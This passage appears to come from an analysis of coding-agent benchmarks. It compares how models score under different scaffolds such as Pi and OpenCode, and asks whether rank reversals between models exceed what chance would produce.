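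In Dan and colleagues' results, the three models averaged 92.2% in Pi and 95.2% in OpenCode. That 3-point difference is larger than the 2.6 points between third and seventh place on their main leaderboard. Inkling ranks tenth of eleven with its mini-SWE-agent score, but its Pi score would put it last, behind Claude Haiku 5.5.

Some changes in rank are only noise. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.3 in two of the scaffolds and lost to it in Pi by only four tasks. Zhang and colleagues counted six reversals in nine comparisons between their three models and took this as a sign that models respond differently to scaffolds. If the models were equally good and chance decided the order each time, we would expect 4.5 reversals.
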